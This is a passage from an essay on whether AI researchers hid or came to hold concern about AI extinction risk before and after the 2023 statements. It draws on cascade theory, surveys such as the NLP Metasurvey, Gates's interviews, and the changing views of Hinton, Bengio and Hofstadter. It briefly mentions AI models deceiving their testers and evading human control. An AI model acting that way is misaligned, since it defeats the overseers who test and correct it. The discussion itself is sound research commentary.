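Bursztyn and colleagues think the men signed up because they now expected less disapproval, not because they had changed their opinions, but they can't be certain because they didn't ask for those opinions again. Sign-ups also rose by about 11 percentage points among the 65 men who had opposed women working, though that group is too small for the result to be reliable. Those men may have been persuaded, or they may still have disagreed but not wanted to look old-fashioned.

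The Saudi case is unusually clear because almost everyone privately agreed. Concern about AI never had that kind of majority. In 2023, at most about half of the researchers surveyed put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. A researcher who thought most of her colleagues put it below 10% would have been roughly right. She would have been badly wrong only if she thought hardly any of them took the risk seriously.

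### When alarm spreads because other people are alarmed

Public alarm can also grow when there was little private concern at first. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, distinguish two ways this happens. The first is an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. For example, Ames appears to think that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but trusts Ames, so he agrees. Cotton would have dismissed Ames alone but takes two people seriously. By the time Entin hears about it, four people agree, and he assumes they can't all be wrong. But he has only Ames's judgment to rely on, because the others agreed by following Ames or people who had followed him.

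This can be reasonable behaviour. Suppose everyone has a private hint about whether a claim is true, each hint is right two times in three, and people state their conclusions in turn. If the first two both conclude that the claim is true, a third person whose own hint points the other way is outnumbered two to one and should agree with them. So should everyone after that. There is a one-in-nine chance that the first two hints are both wrong, and in that case a thousand sensible people can all agree on the wrong answer. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a small shock can reverse such a consensus because it rests on so little information.

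In a reputational cascade, people go along with a claim to win approval, without caring much whether it is true. They may voice an alarm they don't feel, or stop mentioning their doubts. Some do so before anyone pressures them, which Kuran and Sunstein call "reputational insurance". An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may sound worried about it in case the public later decides it was serious.

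The two cascades usually feed each other, because one person's pretence can lead someone else to a sincere belief. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump, where they think fear ran far ahead of the evidence in the late 1970s. In their example, two residents say the area is dangerous. A third doubts it but agrees so that nobody will call him callous. A fourth hears three worried neighbours, doesn't know that one of them is pretending, and becomes sincerely afraid.

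Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily others can picture it, and the likelier it seems. Activists who understand this, whom they call availability entrepreneurs, try to start cascades by drawing attention to vivid cases. The organisers of an open letter about extinction would fit that description. The term is not an accusation, since Kuran and Sunstein say that such people may have selfish or altruistic motives, and that their campaigns often do good by bringing out problems that people had long known about but rarely discussed.

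The same process can also lead people to ignore serious dangers, as Kuran and Sunstein warn in their 1999 article. In one of their examples, a woman who is convinced of a danger acts unconcerned because a prominent columnist, who could damage her career, has dismissed it. The article is more balanced than Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear*, which, according to *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), concentrates on how social forces inflate people's estimates of risk.

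Kuran and Sunstein argue that people who never hear a doubt expressed may stop having it, so that the "unthinkable" becomes the "unthought". If this had happened to AI researchers while eminent colleagues were calling the subject alarmist, they would have had little hidden concern left to express in 2023.

### Which observations tell release from imitation

Much of what people noticed about the 2023 statements fits both release, where signers reveal a concern they already held, and imitation, where they copy one. Both can be sudden, follow a striking event, and begin with famous people and end with cautious ones. Signers may say "I have thought this for years" in either case, because someone who has just joined a popular cause also has reason to say it. The number of signatures doesn't distinguish the two either, since each signature makes the next easier to give in both cases.

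The observations below do separate them. The table divides imitators into people who come to believe the alarm and people who only voice it.

| What one could observe | Hidden concern comes out | People come to share the alarm | People feign the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous and signed opinions before the wave | Anonymous answers are more worried | Little difference | Little difference |
| Anonymous and signed opinions after the wave | The gap narrows because signed opinions change | Both become more worried | Signed opinions are more worried |
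| People's guesses about colleagues' private concern before the wave | Too low | Roughly right | Roughly right |
| Response to learning that many colleagues are privately worried | More willing to speak, same estimate | Estimate rises | More willing to speak, same estimate |
| Response if the leading voices recant | Estimate stays, though some go quiet | Many lose their concern | They drop the subject |

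Anonymous opinions from before the wave are the most useful evidence, because they would show more concern than public ones only if people were keeping their concern private. But they need to come from the same kinds of people who later spoke publicly.

A rise in anonymous concern after the wave is harder to interpret. It rules out the possibilities that researchers were only revealing concern they already had or only pretending to be concerned, but it could come from learning something new about AI or from copying colleagues. The reasons people give can help distinguish the two, although people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe, and relying on a better-informed colleague can be sensible.

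A survey team could easily ask AI researchers to guess their colleagues' answers, using almost exactly the Saudi design. The team would ask each researcher to estimate the risk from AI and guess the median estimate, then show a random half the true median. It would then ask everyone whether they would sign a public statement and, unlike Bursztyn and colleagues, ask for their risk estimates again. If seeing the median made researchers more willing to sign but did not change their estimates, that would point to social pressure. If their estimates moved towards the median, that would point to imitation.

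Even with this experiment, release and imitation may be hard to separate, because release can lead to imitation. The first people to speak may have been worried for years, and younger colleagues who had never thought about the subject may then adopt their view. Concern in anonymous answers would then stay level at first and rise later, as the new opinions spread.

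## Evidence that researchers held back concern, or later held back doubt

Testing for hidden concern requires asking researchers both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked both questions of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out and at about the same time as that year's AI Impacts survey.

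Respondents agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each of a series of statements. They then guessed what share of active researchers in the field would at least weakly agree, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The team received 480 completed surveys and analysed the 327 from people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. Roughly 6,300 researchers met that condition, so about one in twenty responded.

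One statement was that it is plausible that decisions by AI systems could this century cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. The average guess of that share was 37%, according to the conference version of the same paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023).

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
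| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world | 87% | 71% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

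Researchers overestimated their peers' support for scaling by 30 points, so the method could detect a misperception. Their average guess about catastrophe was off by only one point, whereas the Saudi men in the experiment on women's work had underestimated their neighbours' support by 24. If many NLP researchers were quiet about catastrophe in 2022, it was probably not because they generally believed that almost nobody shared their view.

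But an average can be right while many individual guesses are wrong. On whether governments should regulate NLP, 31% of respondents guessed that at most a fifth of their colleagues would agree. In fact 41% did, and the average guess was only six points too low. The same could have happened with catastrophe. Suppose 30% of respondents picked the lowest band, 25% the next, 25% the middle one and 20% the one above that. Counting each band at its midpoint, as the team did, gives an average of exactly 37%, even though 30% of respondents would have guessed that at most a fifth agreed. The guesses of the 36% who did agree matter most, because only they had a concern to hide, but the published averages mix their guesses with everyone else's.

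Michael and colleagues also mention that people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle of the range. This would have pulled the guesses about catastrophe up towards 50% and could have hidden a small underestimate.

Even a researcher who correctly guessed that a third of her colleagues shared her worry might have had a reason to keep quiet, because the other two thirds included people who reviewed her papers. The team asked what colleagues thought, but not how they would treat someone who raised the subject.

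The 36% is also a loose measure of concern about extinction. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Some respondents said "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, since people choose the data, the design and the use. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and underrepresented minorities (53%), and the team suggests this may be because AI already harms these groups. Of the people who expected NLP to do good, 32% also thought such a catastrophe plausible.

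Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the field's main professional association, and more than three quarters of respondents used Twitter. Michael and colleagues advise readers to treat the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because people may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to. That warning applies to confidential surveys in general, since respondents may do this even when nobody else sees their answers.

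### Ninety-seven conversations in early 2022

Interviews can show whether a survey answer reflects a considered view. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks from advanced AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five on recommendation. Gates knew who they were, but the public doesn't, and 83 of them let Gates share their transcripts without names. The interviewees' median age was about 30, and 38 of them were PhD students.

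Most of these researchers (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Gates presented the central argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers meant and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 must have said both.

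In these answers, the interviewees seem to be working out a view as they talk, and Gates remarked that most of them had not thought much about the world fifty years ahead. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Some may have said so out of politeness, since Gates had interviewed them. But if one conversation changed the beliefs of even a quarter of these researchers, many of them can't have had a firm private opinion before it.

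Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they might work on alignment, and 13 showed some interest. The others mostly said that they had different priorities or skills, would need to see the problem in existing systems first, or were not well placed to help. Gates does not list fear of what colleagues would think among the main reasons. But the question was about changing research topic, and a researcher who didn't want to work on alignment might well still fear speaking about extinction.

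The analysis has weaknesses. Gates tended to skip the question about alignment work with people who rejected the argument, to avoid frustrating them. One assistant who hadn't done the interviews sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked the sorting.

Still, the interviews suggest something between hidden concern and no concern. More than half of these researchers accepted a worrying argument when they heard it in private, and most had never had occasion to raise it with anyone else. Such a researcher could answer 5% on a survey in 2022 and sign a statement in 2023 without having hidden anything in between. An outsider comparing the two would see much the same thing if she had been hiding her concern.

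### What witnesses say about silence

Most people who describe silence in the field have campaigned on the risk, and they are usually describing other people's silence. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose on the day of the May 2023 statement that it was a "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that only a handful of people feared disaster. "Many people privately would express concerns", he said.

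Hendrycks was promoting the statement, and he knew what people believed only from what they told him. The Metasurvey allows a partial check of his claim about the misconception and doesn't support it, since NLP researchers' average guess had been right a year earlier. But by "doomers" he may have meant people who think a catastrophe is more than plausible, and he was speaking partly about company leaders, whom the Metasurvey hardly reached.

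David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, wrote the *New Scientist* comment *Facing AI extinction* and says he initiated the May 2023 statement. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was already worried about extinction when he entered the field after 2012, and hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be. Instead he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said that for most of his time in the field, the subject was "taboo" and researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers. He also said that he had seen more researchers become concerned over the years.

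These three remarks fit different explanations of 2023. If nobody was thinking about extinction, there was no concern to hide. If researchers feared for their careers, some of them did have concern to hide. If more of them became concerned over time, beliefs changed. All three can be true of different people or different years, but only the remark about careers supports the idea that researchers voiced an existing worry in 2023, and there Krueger is reporting other people's fears. His own career doesn't illustrate the professional risk very well. By his account he raised the subject at every chance for more than a decade, and he became a professor. Researchers who gave up the subject, or left the field over it, would provide better evidence, but they are harder to find.

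In *Diary of a doomer*, his memoir of arguing about AI risk, Krueger writes that colleagues often dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as "philosophy". When Stuart Russell began to give similar warnings, people in Krueger's part of the field wrote Russell off as a representative of old-fashioned AI. By about 2016 the open mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and describe their own work in areas such as computer vision. If he asked whether they worried that AI might destroy the world, they would say not really, they mostly thought about their research. Krueger felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult.

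He says he still doesn't know what was going on in these conversations. A stranger who changes the subject may be bored, or may be embarrassed by a worry that he shares. Gates's interviews a few years later suggest that most people were more likely bored, or at least had never thought about the subject, than embarrassed.

Ridicule continued outside the field into 2023. In *New Scientist* that April, Krueger wrote that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. A researcher who saw this could reasonably have put off voicing the same worry to a journalist.

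Some people kept softening their words after 2023 for tactical reasons. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* calls people in AI policy "far too cowardly" in how they communicate, and gives as an example SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The essay's author knew some of the drafters and advised them to be much more explicit in the bill about the threat of extinction and to ask for stricter rules. He knows first-hand what he advised, but the drafters might reply that they were being practical, since legislators watered down even the mild version. Either way, they were judging what an audience would accept, not hiding their views from colleagues, who mostly agreed with them.

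In the most recent testimony, which is about executives, Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he heard "the same people express fear privately". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes the passage. Coxon heard these remarks first-hand, but he doesn't name the executives, and nobody else can check what they told him. He had just quit in protest, so he was freer to speak but also had a reason to sharpen the contrast.

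Two people who stayed at Anthropic partly back Coxon up. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with his warning, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Neither confirmed that executives sound calmer in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%, well above the median answer in any AI Impacts round. Either Amodei's private estimate is very high, or Coxon meant other people, or he meant tone rather than numbers.

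### Colleagues' scorn and employers' rules

Krueger and Coxon describe different pressures. A university researcher who talked about extinction in 2015 risked a bad reputation with the people who review papers and fill jobs. A company employee may say nothing in public even if her colleagues completely agree with her, because her employer has a product to sell or she has signed a contract.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is a fairly clear case of pressure from an employer rather than from peers, because colleagues' scorn could hardly damage a Turing Award winner's career. But Google didn't have total control over its staff, since Demis Hassabis, who ran its AI laboratory, signed the extinction statement the same month.

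In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and the company then released most former employees from the promise. The promise ruled out criticism of OpenAI but not forecasts that AI would cause a catastrophe, so it would mainly have hidden people's reasons for their forecasts, such as what they had seen of the company's safety work. Without those reasons, outsiders would have had less cause to believe a former employee who gave a high probability of disaster.

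A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to protect employees who raise concerns about risks, which they said ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction. Four of the five current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the eight former ones. These numbers are too small to show much, but they fit the idea that current employees had more to lose. The four anonymous current employees, all at OpenAI, are the clearest documented case of researchers making their views public while withholding their names.

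Contracts can't explain much of the silence before 2023, because most of the researchers in these surveys were not at companies. Academics made up 73% of the Metasurvey's respondents, and universities rarely stop anybody from discussing extinction. Scorn from colleagues should weaken across a whole field once eminent people speak, as they did in 2023, while an employer's restrictions should end for one person when she resigns, or for all employees when the company approves of their speaking, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the employees' letter of July 2026.

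### Whether doubt went quiet after 2023

If social pressure could keep worried researchers quiet before 2023, it could also have kept doubtful ones quiet afterwards. Once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading laboratories had warned that AI could cause human extinction, a young researcher who thought they were wrong might have preferred not to say so.

Kantrowitz (2023) makes a mild form of the claim in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a column from November of that year. He wrote that warnings of extinction had gone mainstream after ChatGPT, and that several prominent researchers "finally" began to push back hard after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. In TheWrap's version, Andrew Ng called the idea of requiring licences for AI work "massively, colossally dumb", and Yann LeCun accused Max Tegmark, who had helped lead the campaign for a pause,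 of risking catastrophe by holding back AI.

Their public remarks since 2015 show that neither man had been afraid to speak before. By Kantrowitz's own account, they pushed harder that autumn because the government had started to act. Sceptics may ignore a fear they think is silly until it leads to a law, so a few quiet months would not show that they felt intimidated.

Reporters were looking for doubters throughout the spring of 2023. O'Brien (2023) noted in the headline of his 3 May Associated Press story, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that not everyone thought the situation so dire. Thomas Dietterich refused to fill in the AI Impacts survey and then told Scientific American why. His doubt is therefore in the public record but missing from the confidential one, the opposite of what we would expect if he had been hiding it.

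These researchers are famous and have secure jobs, however, and the claim is more plausible for others. Severin Field surveyed ordinary researchers after the 2023 statements for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of his 111 respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and many of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

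Researchers can think the risks are overstated and still take them seriously. In the same survey, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who thinks the real chance is 2%, and that newspapers make it sound like 50%, could easily agree with both. She would be awkward to quote because she fits neither side of the usual story. Public debate may be missing people like her more than it is missing outright sceptics.

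Field's respondents from industry were the most likely to think that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Only about 18 people were in the industry group, so this is weak evidence at best. If anyone was hiding doubt after 2023, engineers at companies whose leaders had signed the statement would be good candidates. Marks's remark that senior people at Anthropic are the most concerned fits this idea, since staff may find it awkward to say that their frightened managers are wrong. But nobody seems to have surveyed the staff of a leading laboratory anonymously and published the results, so the idea that they hid doubt remains a guess.

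Another criticism is that people exaggerate their concern because alarm helps companies. A critic quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* called the May 2023 statement "self-serving hype" on the day it was published. Kantrowitz was more careful. He accepted that people who fear extinction may have reached that view in good faith, but thought that others with different aims were exploiting them. Rules written out of fear could favour large technology firms and hurt open-source developers, who publish their systems for anyone to use. On this account, companies can benefit without anyone lying, by repeating the sincere warnings that suit them.

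In *Diary of a doomer*, Krueger replies that AI safety can't be a corporate scam because the field existed before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies invented the fear, but it doesn't answer Kantrowitz, since an old and sincere idea can still be useful to a company.

Coxon's testimony is evidence against the cruder version of the charge, that executives exaggerated the danger for commercial reasons. If they had, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says they sound calmer in public, and that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". According to the Los Angeles Times, he also accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying how powerful their systems will become, whereas companies using fear as marketing would be expected to boast about it. This is one man's account from 2026, and it can't show what executives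 privately thought in May 2023, but it is the only testimony here that compares the same people's public and private words.

### What nobody has measured

Surveys and testimony both leave open how far researchers' private views differ from what they say. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes the concern its author saw from machine learning researchers on social media as "wildly out of step" with surveys in which half of them gave a 10% chance of catastrophe. A commenter thought the post misread cautious people, and that someone who demands strong evidence before taking a claim seriously may write down 10% when asked without treating it as a belief to act on. Researchers hiding their concern would produce the same mismatch as researchers giving estimates they don't take seriously.

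A list experiment, which Bursztyn's team used to check Saudi men's answers, could show whether researchers hide their views even from survey teams. Nobody appears to have run one on AI researchers. Suppose a team recruited 2,778 of them, as many as answered AI Impacts in 2023, and split them into three groups of 926. The first group would report how many of four harmless statements they agree with, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year". The second would do the same with a fifth statement added, "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". The third would be asked directly whether they agree with the extinction statement. If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50% of researchers would agree with the extinction statement. If only 40% of the third group said yes, about 10% of researchers would be concealing their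 concern.

The method is noisy, because most of the variation in people's counts comes from the harmless statements. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error on that 10-point gap would be almost 10 points either way, so even a survey of this size could only just detect it. The team could reduce the noise by choosing harmless statements that nearly everyone answers the same way, but this would risk revealing individual answers, since anyone who agrees with all five statements must agree with the extra one. The same team could look for hidden doubt by replacing the extra statement with "Warnings of extinction from AI are mostly nonsense" and recruiting laboratory employees.

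Most researchers probably have little reason to hide their views from an anonymous questionnaire, and more reason to hide them from colleagues. To measure the effect of publicity, a survey team could tell a random half of its respondents that it would publish their answers with their names. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a forum post about an earlier and smaller survey, suspected that publicity would favour lower estimates. The same comment listed chance, and respondents' knowledge of who was asking, as other possible causes of that survey's result. A randomised experiment could separate these explanations, except that many people would refuse to answer under their own names. Their refusals would be informative, but the team wouldn't know what they would have said.

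Repeating the Metasurvey would be simpler. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that views might have changed since they ran it. If researchers now guessed that 60% of their colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible when only 40% did, doubters would have a mistaken reason to keep quiet. If they guessed 20%, concerned researchers would have a mistaken reason to do so.

Gates's interviews come close to recording what researchers were hiding in 2022, which no new survey can recover. They contain what 97 identified researchers, most of them chosen at random, said in private nine months before ChatGPT. With the researchers' permission, Gates could compare the transcripts with what the same people later said or signed in public, and ask them the same questions again. This would show how many of those who spoke up after 2023 were already worried when interviewed, and how many of those who had called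 the argument invalid kept saying so.

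## Researchers who say they changed their minds

Nobody has compared Gates's private transcripts with what the same people said after 2023. But a few famous researchers made dated remarks about AI long before ChatGPT and have since explained how their views changed. With two dated statements from the same person, we can ask whether she changed her mind about when capable AI would arrive or about how dangerous it would be.

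### A nearer date can quadruple the risk on its own

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of capable AI by 2045 and puts the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if such AI is built, at 10%. Her probability of catastrophe by 2045 is 2%. Then GPT-4 comes out, and she raises the chance of capable AI by 2045 to 80%. Her probability of catastrophe by 2045 rises to 8%, though she has learned nothing about whether people could control such a system. A colleague starts with the same numbers and keeps the 20% estimate, but raises the conditional risk from 10% to 40%, perhaps after watching a model deceive its testers. His probability of catastrophe by 2045 also rises from 2% to 8%.

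| | Capable AI by 2045 | Conditional risk | Catastrophe by 2045 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 20% | 10% | 2% | 9.5% |
| She brings the date forward | 80% | 10% | 8% | 9.5% |
| He sees more danger | 20% | 40% | 8% | 38% |

The last column assumes that both of them always thought capable AI was 95% likely by 2100. That deadline is distant enough that the date AI arrives hardly matters, so the figure for 2100 shows which of them changed their mind about the danger. Both can truthfully tell a reporter that their estimate has quadrupled, and reporters rarely ask for an estimate with a second deadline. The AI Impacts extinction questions have either a hundred-year deadline or none, so the answers would reflect his change but not hers.

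### Geoffrey Hinton

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes Hinton talking with Nick Bostrom at the end of a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070," and added, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

When Bostrom asked Hinton what he meant by the second remark, Hinton talked about governments, which he thought would use AI to terrorize people. But the remark sounds like despair about controlling AI, and it may have been. Earlier that day Bostrom had complained that some people think the control problem is probably hopeless, others think it will solve itself, and both groups conclude there is no need to make an effort now. Hinton was clearer about control when the reporter asked whether people could control an AI. He said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control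 its mother because of biological hardwiring, he said, but otherwise there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton gave no probability in 2015, so we can't say how likely he thought a catastrophe was if advanced AI were built, but it doesn't sound as if he thought the risk was low. He expected such AI to be well over fifty years away.

In May 2023, after leaving Google so that he could speak more freely, Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. This was a change of mind about capability. MIT Sloan reported that he had long believed computer models were less powerful than the human brain. He now thought they were very close to human intelligence and would go well past it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed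 the warning signs* quotes him telling the BBC that they weren't more intelligent than us, as far as he could tell, but "soon may be".

His reason was the way digital systems learn. People can pass on what they learn only slowly, by talking or writing. A company can run thousands of copies of the same AI model, let each learn from different material, and then combine what they have learned. Fortune (2023) quotes his comparison with 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. This was mainly a reason to expect smarter machines sooner. It may also have made the danger look worse, since a system that learns this way could get much further ahead of us, but he already had the argument about control. He repeated that argument on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, with the same example of the baby and its mother, according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan*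 (2024).

The probabilities he has given since then have changed much less than the dates.

| When | When he expected AI to overtake people | Probability of extinction or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2070 at the earliest | no figure |
| 2023 | much sooner than he had thought | about 10% |
| December 2024 | progress "much faster" than expected | 10–20% within thirty years |
| April 2025 | no new date | 10–20% |
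| 9 September 2026 | perhaps ten years, perhaps less | 10% within ten years "not unreasonable" |
| Later in September 2026 | no new date | 10–20% |

When the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton in December 2024 whether his estimate of the risk from AI had changed, he said not really, and gave a range of 10–20%. The politician Sajid Javid, another guest on the programme, pointed out that this was higher than his earlier figure of 10%. Both were right in a way, because the number had gone up, but Hinton may have been describing the same vague feeling more honestly.

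The September 2026 figure looks like a rise, because it gives the same number for a much shorter period. A risk of 10–20% over thirty years, spread evenly, would be about 3.5–7% per decade, so 10% within one decade would be a real increase. His time horizon had shrunk by then, which could explain the increase. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports him saying that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less.

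But the BBC's presenter had suggested the 10% figure to him the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, and he agreed that it was not unreasonable, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also told her that 1% would be "very foolish" and that nobody really knew how to make the estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton called his 10–20% figure more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. The following month he said he gives numbers to tell people the risk is serious, Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) reports. He said that if someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on. Because he chooses the numbers to warn people, they are a form of public expression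 and show only roughly what he believes.

In a question-and-answer session with METR in June 2024, he also said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he quoted a lower figure because other people he respected thought the risk was lower. That is a sensible way to form an estimate, but it means his public figure could rise simply because his colleagues had become more worried.

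One of his later ideas might have lowered the conditional risk. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became smarter than them. The idea draws on the one exception he had allowed in 2015, the baby who controls its mother. His estimates in September 2026 were no lower, so he evidently didn't think anyone had worked out how to give AI such instincts.

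The clearest change in Hinton's record is in when he expects AI to surpass human intelligence. The AI Impacts surveys found the same pattern among ordinary researchers between 2022 and 2023.

### Yoshua Bengio

In 2015 Bengio told Popular Science that researchers were far from building a machine as intelligent as a mouse and would be baffled if they could do it soon. He thought some journalists and scientists were spreading a fear of AI out of all proportion to reality. His claim was about timing, and he has since withdrawn it. "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries," he said in a TED talk quoted by International Business Times, "but it might be just in a few years."

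Yoshua Bengio's 2023 essays show that his view of the danger changed too. In *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, published that May, he argued that brains are biological machines, so computers should eventually be able to do what brains do, and then do it better because computers are faster and can share what they learn. He wrote that such a system could become dangerous if, for example, a malicious person gave it a destructive goal, or it pursued a harmless-looking goal in a way its designers had not foreseen. None of these steps depends on when such a system arrives, so he could have written most of the essay in 2015.

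In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Yoshua Bengio wrote that for most of his career, his research seemed so far from human abilities that he gave little thought to its harmful uses. He also had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He thought emotion was another obstacle, because researchers find it painful to suspect that their life's work may contribute to something terrible, and so push the thought away or look for arguments that excuse them.

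Bengio's account doesn't fit neatly with either hidden concern or new evidence. He says he was not concealing a worry, but he had access to the arguments for years. David Krueger, who trained at Bengio's institute, says he raised the subject of extinction at every chance. The new systems seem to have made Bengio take those arguments seriously. If he is right about the emotional obstacle, some of the 5% and 0% answers in the surveys may come from people who have not let themselves think the question through.

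But the essay also explains away disagreement. People who still think the risk is small can be accused of denial, which they can't easily disprove. The same reasoning applies to people who have spent two years warning the world, since they would also find it painful to conclude that they were wrong.

Bengio's concern has since become more specific. In March 2026, according to International Business Times, he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He worries most about agency, a system's ability to act rather than only answer questions. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition concluded that today's deployed systems cannot take control of humanity.

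### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds can arise from simple parts. He had always thought that machines could in principle match human intelligence, but believed this was too far off to worry about. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist that GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT, was clueless. It had given him and a colleague a world record for walking across the English Channel. A year later, he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, that he thought about AI practically every day, and that he felt it would soon eclipse human beings.

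This is about as sharp a change as anyone has described, and the written record supports at least the date. But Hofstadter had been afraid before. *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), by his former student Melanie Mitchell, opens with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the engineers he was terrified. He feared that simple methods might be enough to imitate what he most valued in human minds, such as the music of Chopin, not that machines would kill people.

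In 2023 Douglas Hofstadter was still talking mainly about humanity being left behind. That makes him hard to place in a survey, because his word "eclipsed" might count as "permanent and severe disempowerment", the phrase AI Impacts uses, or might not count as a catastrophe at all. People often cite him with Hinton and Bengio as a third scientist who came to fear extinction, which isn't quite what he said.

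### People whose concern was already on record

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, answered questions about AI risk for the forum LessWrong in June 2011. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen.

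In October 2023 Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He had signed the statement on AI extinction risk that May. But he had already said more under his own name in 2011, so we can't learn from his signature what new evidence showed or what had become safe to say. The AI Impacts surveys show that the rest of the field has since moved towards his date.

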